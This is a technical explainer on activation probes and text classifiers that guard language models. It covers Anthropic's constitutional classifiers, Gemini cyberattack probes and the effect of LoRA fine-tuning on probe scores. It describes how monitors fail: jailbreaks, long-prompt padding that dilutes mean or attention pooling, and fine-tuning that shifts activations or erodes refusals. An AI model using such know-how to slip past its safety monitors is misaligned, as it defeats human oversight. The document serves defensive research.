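# Activation probes as safeguards on fine-tuned language models

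## How a probe reads a model, and what fine-tuning changes

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes while handling a request and scores some property of that request, such as whether the user wants help with something harmful. AI companies run probes as safeguards, sometimes alongside a second model that reads the same conversation as text. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the served model (the one that answers the user), because that model has to compute the numbers anyway. But the numbers depend on the served model's weights, and many companies sell fine-tuning, which changes those weights. The customer supplies examples of the answers it wants, and the company trains the model further on them. A probe that worked before fine-tuning may not work after it.

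### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors at a token's position and earlier positions to compute a correction, which it adds to that token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at a given token after a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state. For example, the activation after layer 31 is the token's starting vector plus the corrections from layers 1 to 31.

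Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and represents each token at each layer as a vector of 8,192 numbers, so a conversation of a thousand tokens produces about 655 million numbers in the residual stream. Hardly any of these numbers means much alone, but directions in the space are more useful. For some properties, a flat boundary mostly separates the activations of prompts that have the property from those of prompts that don't.

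### The linear probe

A linear probe is such a boundary. For a prompt x it computes

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

where h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer, w is a vector of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h(x) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The system flags the prompt if s(x) is above a threshold T. Many probes also squash the score into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, which leaves the order of the prompts as it was.

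To get w and b, a developer collects prompts, labels each one as harmful or benign, runs them through the model and stores the activations. Logistic regression then finds the w and b that best separate the two groups. The model's weights stay fixed. The developer picks T afterwards, typically by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used this method on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious real-world harm, such as those containing bad medical advice. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. The researchers chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation (repeatedly training on one part of the data and testing on the rest). Once they had stored the activations, training took at most two hours on one graphics processor.

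A prompt has one activation vector per token, so the developer also needs a pooling rule that turns them into one score. The simplest rule uses only the last token, whose vector can carry information from everything before it. Mean pooling averages the scores of all tokens, and max pooling takes the highest. An attention probe learns a second vector that sets each token's weight in the average. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules and found that attention performed best overall, with the mean close behind, while the last token did consistently badly. That result may not apply to other targets, since their target, "high stakes", often depends on the whole conversation. The last-token rule is still in use. Duan (2026) uses it throughout *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it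 alongside mean and attention pooling.

### What a separate classifier does differently

The usual alternative to a probe is a classifier that is a second language model, with its own weights, and reads the text of the request, the answer or both. McKenzie and colleagues built two kinds for comparison. For the first, they replaced a model's output layer with a classification layer and trained the whole model on the same data as the probe. For the second, they asked an unmodified model whether the conversation was high-stakes and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies.

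A separate classifier model has to process the whole conversation from scratch. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a classifier with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe needs 16,384 operations per token, about a million times fewer. Their figure excludes the computation that produces the activations. This is reasonable for a company that already runs the model to serve users, but not for anyone who would have to run it just to get the activations.

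The ratio of a million also makes the saving in total computation sound bigger than it is. Serving the 70-billion-weight model takes about 140 billion operations per token. An 8-billion-weight classifier that reads every token once adds around 11% to that, which is the amount saved by removing it. Figures from deployed systems are of this order. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports 23.7% extra compute for an earlier set of separate classifiers and about 1% for the combined system that followed.

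The two safeguards also depend on different weights. A separate classifier is a fixed function of text. If a customer fine-tunes the served model, the classifier may receive unfamiliar answers, but the classifier itself doesn't change. A probe is a function of h(x), which the served model computes. Duan also says that developers can easily reuse a text-level safeguard across models, whereas a probe belongs to one checkpoint (one saved version of the weights).

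### Error rates and AUROC

Suppose a probe has threshold T = 1.0 and a tester runs ten prompts through it. The scores here are invented.

| Prompts | Scores | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful | 3.1, 2.4, 1.6, 1.2, 0.3 | 4 |
| Five benign | 1.4, 0.2, −0.5, −1.1, −1.9 | 1 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 20%. Both rates depend on the threshold T as well as on the probe. If the tester raises T to 1.5, the false-positive rate drops to zero and the true-positive rate to 60%. The probe's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

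AUROC is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The table has 25 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 23 of them. The two exceptions pair the benign prompt at 1.4 with the harmful prompts at 1.2 and 0.3. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe with an AUROC above 0.9 can still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. Most traffic is benign, so a host has to keep the false-positive rate low. Even a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless requests. The probes that McKenzie and colleagues tested had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on datasets unlike their training data, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model classifier in the comparison caught only 55%.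 McKenzie and colleagues concluded that a probe suits the first stage of a cascade, where it checks all traffic using little compute and passes selected exchanges to a classifier that uses more. A false alarm at that stage uses some extra compute, but the user never notices it.

### Hosted fine-tuning and LoRA

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe hosted fine-tuning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. The customer uploads a file of example conversations. The vendor trains the model on them in its own environment and gives the customer a new address to send requests to, but keeps the weights hidden. Training adjusts the weights to make the customer's target answers more probable. The standard objective has no term for keeping the activations close to those a probe was trained on.

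Changing all the weights for every customer would leave the vendor with a full copy of the model for each. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the cheaper method that has since become common. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns an addition to it that is the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

W + BA

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number that the developer chooses. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

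A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size of those in GPT-3, has 150,994,944 entries. With r = 4, B and A together have 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304, fewer by a factor of 1,536. Because LoRA also skips many of the matrices, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for one tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. A vendor can keep one base model in memory and swap in a different customer's adapter (the pair B and A) as requests arrive. The vendor can also add BA into W permanently, which gives the same outputs.

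A small file can still change the activations a lot. The original layer maps an input vector u to Wu, while the tuned layer maps it to Wu + BAu. The extra term changes what the layer adds to the residual stream, so every later layer receives a different input. At the probe's layer, the activation for the same prompt x changes from h(x) to h′(x) = h(x) + Δh(x). LoRA as Hu and colleagues designed it goes into every layer, though an adapter placed only in layers above the probe would leave the prompt's activations at the probe unchanged.

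Meanwhile w, b and T are what they were. A probe that a host carries over like this, unchanged, is a frozen probe, and its new score is

s′(x) = w·h′(x) + b = s(x) + w·Δh(x).

Fine-tuning changes the probe's score only through the last term, w·Δh(x). Activations can move a long way without affecting the score if they move at right angles to w. If w·Δh(x) is the same for every prompt, all scores shift by the same amount. Adding 1.0 to every score in the table above leaves the AUROC at 0.92, but the probe now flags all five harmful prompts and two of the benign ones, which doubles the false-positive rate. Subtracting 1.0 instead makes it flag only two of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones. A new threshold would fix either problem. It is worse if w·Δh(x) differs from prompt to prompt, because harmful and benign prompts can then change places in the ranking, and no choice of T restores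 the old order. Duan found that frozen probes often lose ranking accuracy after LoRA tuning, but rarely after the weights are only compressed.

### Why a tuned model needs checking at all

Fine-tuning on data that look harmless can weaken a model's refusals, so a host may still need safeguards at serving time even if it has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues gave the first clear evidence of this. They tuned two models for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged maximally harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

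Newer models show the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same set of harmful instructions. Full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised its rate of harmful compliance from 6.2% to 75.4%. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 14 points, so a careful customer would not keep the resulting model. The paper's LoRA runs look more like what a hosted service sells. After 100 examples, the rate fell to 2.4%. After 5,000, it was 44.8%, with a loss of only about 3 points on MMLU, which a customer could easily miss. But the same LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples raised the rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

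Results for other tuning data are just as uneven. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially weakened the refusals of two models, though less than openly harmful data did. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tuned four small models on the same problems. The share of harmful answers rose from 9.4% to 11.2% for Llama-3.2-1B but fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. The direction of the change could depend on which set of harmful prompts they used. Their automatic judge also sometimes marked a single meaningless letter as unsafe, when it came from a model that had learnt to answer everything as multiple choice. Harmless fine-tuning therefore does not reliably damage refusals, but a host cannot tell from the customer's file whether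 a particular job has done so.

Some evidence suggests that a probe could help in the cases where a tuned model no longer refuses. Guo and colleagues decoded the activations of their tuned Llama layer by layer and found that the signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, as in the original, but a stronger signal for compliance now overtook it. Copying the original model's final-layer activation into the tuned model restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take speech as input, where tuning suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm in place.

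Even if h′(x) still contains the information, the probe can use it only if it lies along the old w. A host therefore has to know whether a probe on a tuned model still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones and, if it does, whether the old threshold still gives the error rates the host chose it for. The host also has to know how much it would cost to run a separate classifier instead, since customers' fine-tuning would not change that classifier's weights.

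## Anthropic's probes and the classifiers they are combined with

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began guarding them with separate classifiers in early 2025. By December it was testing a system that runs a probe first. Its researchers published compute requirements and attack results for both designs and for several experiments in between, so readers can work out how much computation the probe saves and how much protection is lost.

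### Two classifiers that read text

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get a model to answer when it would normally refuse. They were most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in a field. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, so someone who needs help with all of them has to get past the safeguards repeatedly.

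Their system uses two language models as classifiers to monitor the served model. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer as it is generated. After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The classifiers' training data came from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. Language models wrote example prompts and answers for each topic, and the researchers created more by translating these, rewording them and putting them into the form of known jailbreaks.

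In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak for a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For a more practical version, the researchers built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, a difference of about 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this difference is not statistically significant. It also reports a week-long public trial in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on attacks and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

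The two classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the served model. Sharma and colleagues based this estimate on Anthropic's prices rather than on measured computation. They took the average length of 1,000 real exchanges and multiplied the tokens each model would process by the price per token. The average exchange had 19,323 prompt tokens and 607 answer tokens. Prompts therefore make up about 97% of what the two classifiers read, so a cheaper system has to make most of its savings on prompts.

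Smaller classifiers would also save money, but they would detect less. When the researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones consistently caught more at a fixed false-positive rate. The served model is usually larger than any classifier a company would want to pay for, and it has already processed the prompt. Sharma and colleagues mentioned probes as a way to use that processing, but thought it unclear whether probes alone could match the robustness of classifiers.

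### Reusing the served model's work

Later in 2025, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes, on prompts only. The training set contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and was an early version of the one Sharma and colleagues used. The served model was the largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models.

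They fitted linear probes to the activations by logistic regression and tried three ways of dealing with the many tokens in a prompt. One of these, the mean probe, averages the activations over the whole prompt and scores the average. This works badly on long prompts. If 50 tokens out of 10,000 are about a weapon, they make up 0.5% of the average, and the rest of the text can easily hide them.

The running-average probe has the same training but scores every token separately when in use. With s_t as the score of token t, squashed into the range from 0 to 1, it computes

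EMA_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · EMA_(t−1)

starting from zero (EMA stands for exponential moving average). The prompt's score is the highest value that EMA_t reaches. Suppose that ordinary tokens score 0. A single stray token with a score of 1 raises the running average to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875. However much harmless text comes before or after, the maximum stays where it was.

For the suffix probe, the researchers added a question to the end of the prompt asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, then read the activation at the last token. The served model has to process the added text, which takes more compute and slightly delays the answer.

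Anthropic's researchers also tried a method between a probe and a full classifier. They copied the served model's final layer and retrained the copy to answer the added question with "harmful" or "not". The copy takes its input from the layers below, which the served model has already run. In other versions, they copied and retrained the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers. The original layers still produce the model's answers, so retraining the copy can't change those answers.

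The test set had about 4,000 harmful prompts derived from a fixed list of dangerous questions. Some of these prompts were disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data. Another 2,500 harmful prompts came from people who had attacked the earlier classifiers. The harmless prompts included many that look harmful, so false-positive rates are higher on this set than on normal traffic.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the classifiers using a variant of AUROC. The ordinary AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. A company could accept only false-positive rates below 1%, but these take up just a hundredth of the horizontal axis. The researchers therefore used a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 10%, on which rates below 1% take up half. The table orders the classifiers roughly from best to worst on this measure and gives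 each one's cost as a share of the served model's cost.

| Classifier | Added cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size separate classifier | 100% | Best |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | A little below the full-size classifier |
| Separate classifier, large | 25% | About level with the retrained layer |
| Separate classifier, medium | 9% | Above the two better probes |
| Running-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the medium and small classifiers |
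| Suffix probe | 3% | About level with the running-average probe |
| Separate classifier, small | 2% | Below the two better probes |
| Separate classifier, extra small | 0.6% | Above the mean probe |
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worst |

According to the paper's summary, retrained final layers outperform a separate classifier a quarter of the served model's size, and probes match a classifier 2% of its size. The retrained layer's lead is small, and the two are described as "similar" in the results section. Any gain from retraining more layers was within the variation between training runs. The claim for probes is if anything modest, since the better two beat the 2% classifier. But that comparison depends heavily on pooling. With the same kind of training, the probe with mean pooling did worse than a classifier only 0.6% of the served model's size. McKenzie and colleagues had better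 results with mean pooling, but on a different task.

Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret, so the cost figures marked as illustrative are assumptions. If a probe can replace a classifier that accounts for about 2% of a host's serving costs, the host saves only that 2%, which is hardly worth a new dependence on the served model's weights. The probe saves much more if it lets the host run a large classifier on only a small part of its traffic.

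Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this with a cascade whose second stage was the full-size classifier. If the first stage costs C₁, the second costs C₂, and a fraction f of harmless prompts goes on to the second, the total is

C = C₁ + f · C₂.

With the running-average probe as the first stage and f = 5%, this comes to 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the served model's compute, compared with 100% for running the full-size classifier on everything. They found that the best first stages cut compute more than tenfold without much loss of detection. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but if the total must stay under 5%, the probe is better because the retrained layer alone uses nearly all of that.

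The red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) in this study were attacking text classifiers on Claude 3.5 models and did not know about the probes. The researchers warned that probes might do worse when attacked directly, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. They also thought that small classifiers might match the probes if trained on much more data.

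### One classifier for the whole exchange

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described the next system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They rebuilt the text classifiers and then added a probe. They started with a weakness of the 2025 design, which is that its output classifier reads the answer without the prompt, and some answers look harmless until one knows what the user asked.

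Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then monitors the answer in that context. To compare the designs, Anthropic paid red-teamers to look for attacks and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities they found. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half. But the exchange classifier uses 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model now reads both the prompt and the answer, whereas a smaller model used to read the answer.

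To reduce compute, the researchers built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first, an internal model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, screened all the traffic and passed about 10% to the second, a version of Haiku 4.5. If running the Haiku classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so replacing it with something that needs almost no compute would still save a lot.

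### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

A probe in that position has to give a score while the served model is still writing, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several hundred harmless tokens, and a harmless exchange may begin with the same ones. If training treats every token of the harmful exchange as harmful, it pulls the probe's estimate for that shared beginning towards 50%, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

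Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to ordinary logistic regression. The first is smoothing. At each token t the probe computes a raw score, w·h_t + b, where h_t is now the activations of all layers joined into one vector. Training uses z_t, the average of the last 16 raw scores, so a single odd token has little effect, but a harmful passage raises the average for as long as it lasts. In use, the system replaces this window with a running average like the one above, so it has to store only one number.

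The second change is to weight the training loss. The loss at a token is the usual cross-entropy, or minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The total for an exchange is a weighted sum over its tokens, with weights

weight_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over all scored tokens u. Tokens with high scores get nearly all the weight.

Suppose an exchange has three scored positions, with z = −4, −4 and 3. Their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The table gives the loss if the exchange is harmful and if it is harmless.

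| Correct label | Plain average of the losses | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has done well, because it gave low scores to the harmless beginning and a high one where the harm appeared. The plain average still penalises it heavily for the low early scores, while the weighted loss is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the one high score is a false alarm that would have cut off a legitimate answer, and the weighted loss is about three times the plain one.

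The researchers trained such a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of the data they had for the text classifiers. More data didn't help. For labels, they used probabilities from a classifier built from Sonnet 4, but the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well. They then tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in any training set. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

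At that threshold, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. Probes that lacked the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers did worse. Reading every layer still takes very little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

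This is a much stronger result than the one from 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable. The new probe reads all layers, it reads the answer as well as the prompt, and its training suits the task better. The sizes of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 are also secret, so nobody outside Anthropic can express the match with Haiku 4.5 as a percentage of the served model's size. The attack rate alone makes the probe look somewhat too good. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, and the researchers cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. The average prompt in Anthropic's traffic a year earlier was almost that long, so many real prompts are probably longer, and the first probes had trouble with long prompts.

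### Why a probe and a classifier do better together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also averaged the scores of pairs of classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through far fewer attacks than either alone. Combining the Haiku 4.5 classifier with the smaller text classifier helped only modestly, although that pair takes more compute to run.

Averaging helps when the two scores go wrong in different places. Suppose that each score equals the true harmfulness of the exchange plus an error, that both errors have variance v, and that the correlation between them is ρ. The error of the average then has variance

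v · (1 + ρ) / 2.

If both classifiers always make the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and averaging them does not reduce the variance. Averaging reduces the variance by 5% when ρ is 0.9 and by 25% when ρ is 0.5.

The researchers found that the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier ranked attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's also stopped more attacks, which wouldn't happen if the correlation were low only because the probe's scores were random. The researchers may slightly overstate the gain, because they chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it. But this can't explain much of the gain, since equal weights did almost as well.

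The paper measures this difference between the probe and the text classifiers but doesn't establish its cause. One plausible cause is that they start from different models. A small classifier may fail on a prompt because the text is too difficult for it, for example in a rare language. The served model has to process the same text well enough to give a useful answer, so its activations are likely to contain what the small classifier missed. However, a linear probe can only draw a flat boundary through those activations, which the served model computes for another purpose. A classifier with all its weights trained for the task can learn finer distinctions, such as between a dangerous question and an ordinary chemistry question. This would fit with the probe's extra false alarms on scientific requests.

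Another reason Anthropic gives is that an attacker can trick a model's output more easily than its "internal representations". The published tests don't show this, because red-teamers never attacked the probe alone. It may still be true, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had suggested the opposite.

A cascade can also benefit when the probe and the large classifier make different errors, even though it doesn't average their scores. In the 2025 study, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier did alone on all prompts. The probe passed some harmless prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged, and with a low enough threshold it let through few harmful ones. The researchers noted that this gain could disappear if attackers learnt to get past the probe, because the large classifier would then never check their prompts.

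### The production system and its results

The final design combines the two ideas. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the answer is being written. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system decides by

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning that the system scored traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalated.

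| System | Served model | Cost relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

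Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of it. The newer Haiku model and more efficient software contributed a factor of about 3. Screening with a smaller text classifier contributed another factor of 1.8, bringing the total to 5.4. The probe then contributed a further factor of 8, which follows from the escalation rates. The cascade of text classifiers used 0.43 times the compute of a full Haiku 4.5 pass. With a first stage that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, that figure falls to 0.055, and 0.43 / 0.055 is about 8.

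As a share of the cost of serving the model, 3.5% of the 23.7% reported in 2025 would be about 0.8%. Anthropic gives a figure of roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4. A host already running the cascade of text classifiers would be spending 27.8% of 23.7%, or between 6% and 7%, on the cascade, so the probe would save it about 6% of its serving costs. These conversions are rough because the 23.7% figure is for an older served model and an older version of the classifiers.

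Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the first system's 0.38%, which came from the sample of 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured their own version of the old design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third. The exchange classifier and the cascade of text classifiers, neither of which uses a probe, refused slightly less than the final system.

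In about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. The researchers call this the strongest result of the four systems, and the final system did have the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query. But the counts are too small to show that it is more robust than the earlier systems. At the exchange classifier's rate, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries is 1.75, and the chance of finding one or none is nearly half. Even at the rate of the old two-classifier design, that chance is about 12%. These calculations treat each discovery as independent and the earlier rates as exact. The evidence that the final system saves compute is therefore much better than the evidence that it is more robust, though it is still a good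 result for probes that a system using so much less compute did no worse.

Anthropic still uses safeguards of this kind. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological uses on all of Anthropic's recent frontier models, and new classifiers for areas such as cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, says that probes similar to Constitutional Classifiers monitor cyber misuse.

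### Moving the probe to another model

Neither of Anthropic's probe papers tests a probe on weights that changed after the probe was trained. The 2025 probes were trained and used on a Claude 3 Sonnet model, those in the 2026 experiments on Sonnet 4, and the production probe on Sonnet 4.5. The researchers do not report how a probe trained on one model would perform on the next, or on a fine-tuned copy of the same model.

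The text classifiers depended less on the particular model they guarded. In the comparison above, the old design guarded Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Opus 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that this difference hardly affects the result, because the robustness of a guarded system depends mainly on the classifier. A probe cannot be moved between models in this way, because its input comes from the served model. Neither can the retrained final layer of the 2025 study, which would receive changed activations if a customer's fine-tuning altered the layers below.

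A separate second-stage classifier gives only limited protection against this. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probe's score by 2 on every exchange. For exchanges that still reach the classifier, the final score drops by 0.55 × 2 = 1.1, even though the classifier's own score is unchanged. Other exchanges no longer reach the classifier because their probe scores now fall below the escalation threshold. A rise in the probe's score would instead raise the final score and send more harmless exchanges to the classifier, which takes more compute to run.

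Anthropic's own releases don't raise this problem. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same model with different safeguards, so a probe trained on the shared weights would read the same activations in both. When Anthropic releases a new model, it can train a new probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe training a linear probe as extremely efficient, but don't otherwise report what it takes to do this for a new model. They found that recomputing the activations during training was faster than storing and reloading them, and they could train several probes at once on the same activations.

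*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) lists the steps of retraining a probe for a successor model: collecting labelled prompts again, extracting the new model's activations and refitting the probe. Anthropic could probably reuse its labelled exchanges, since the labels describe the text and would hold for any model. Most of the remaining work would be running the new model over the training data once, which is little work for a company that releases a few models a year. A fine-tuning service gets new weights with every customer's job, so it would have to repeat that run and check the new threshold for each tuned model it wanted to guard with a fresh probe.

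## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has built probes for its Gemini models and found that the probes can fail badly even when the model's weights stay the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Some standard designs, trained on short prompts, missed most attacks hidden in very long ones. The researchers fixed this by changing how a probe combines the scores of a prompt's tokens. Their findings informed the probes that Google later deployed in Gemini, although the published results come from test sets, not live use.

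### What the probes had to detect

Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard for probes to detect because they closely resemble legitimate requests. Security engineers looking for weaknesses in their own software ask questions like an attacker's, and ordinary programming questions are also fairly similar.

The probes read only the prompt, so unlike Anthropic's later probes, they can't react to what the model writes. They take activations from a single layer about halfway up the model. The training set was small and contained no long prompts. It had 1,928 examples from the short attack dataset, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 conversations in which the user works up to an attack over several turns.

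The researchers deliberately made the test sets different from the training data. They created long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short harmless and harmful requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other tests used known jailbreaks, attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and harmless questions about security.

To set each probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues used two validation sets, one of ordinary short prompts and one of short attacks. They chose the threshold with the lowest value of

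error = (50 · false-positive rate + 5 · miss rate) / 55

where the miss rate is the share of attacks that the probe fails to flag. One extra false alarm per hundred ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra misses per hundred attacks. Suppose that one threshold gives a false-positive rate of 0.2% and a miss rate of 12%, and a lower one gives 0.8% and 8%. The errors are 1.27% and 1.45%, so the rule picks the first, although it misses half as many attacks again.

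All the ordinary prompts in the test set involved programming, but none of those in the validation set did. The probe and its threshold were therefore both tested on inputs unlike the ones used to develop them.

### How a long prompt hides a short attack

The simplest probe in the study is a linear probe with mean pooling, which averages the scores of all tokens in a prompt. Suppose an attack takes up 200 tokens that score 4 each, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is (200 × 4 − 300) / 500 = 1, and the probe flags it. At 1,000 tokens the average falls to 0. At 900,000 tokens it is −0.999, while a harmless prompt scores −1. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because the average scores of harmless prompts are likely to differ by much more than 0.001.

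In the tests, this probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks, compared with 13.7% of the short ones. Anthropic's researchers had found the same weakness in their first mean probe.

An attention probe ought to do better, since it learns which tokens matter. The version in the Gemini study first uses a small neural network to turn the activation h_j at each token j into a shorter vector y_j. It then computes

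score = Σ exp(q·y_j) · (v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

where training sets the vectors q and v. Here v·y_j is the token's score and exp(q·y_j) is its weight in the average. The full probe has ten "heads", each with its own q and v, and adds up their results.

This can still fail when the prompt is long. If q·y_j is 6 higher for the tokens of the same attack than for the rest, each attack token has about 403 times the weight of an ordinary token. In the 500-token prompt, the attack tokens have 99.6% of the total weight and the score is almost 4. In the 900,000-token prompt, there are so many ordinary tokens that the attack tokens have only 8% of the weight, and the score drops to −0.59.

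The attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks and flagged none of the 812 harmless long prompts in the test set. These results show that it flagged too little on long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues at one point describe its problem as flagging too much.

### Pooling rules for long prompts

The first repair, which the researchers call MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

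score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

where h runs over the heads. Each head takes the score of its highest-scoring token, however many other tokens there are. In the example, the attack still scores 4 at 900,000 tokens.

A maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score highly by accident. If one harmless token in a million does so, the chance of a false alarm is 0.05% for a prompt of 500 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. (This treats tokens as independent, which they aren't, but the risk still grows with length.)

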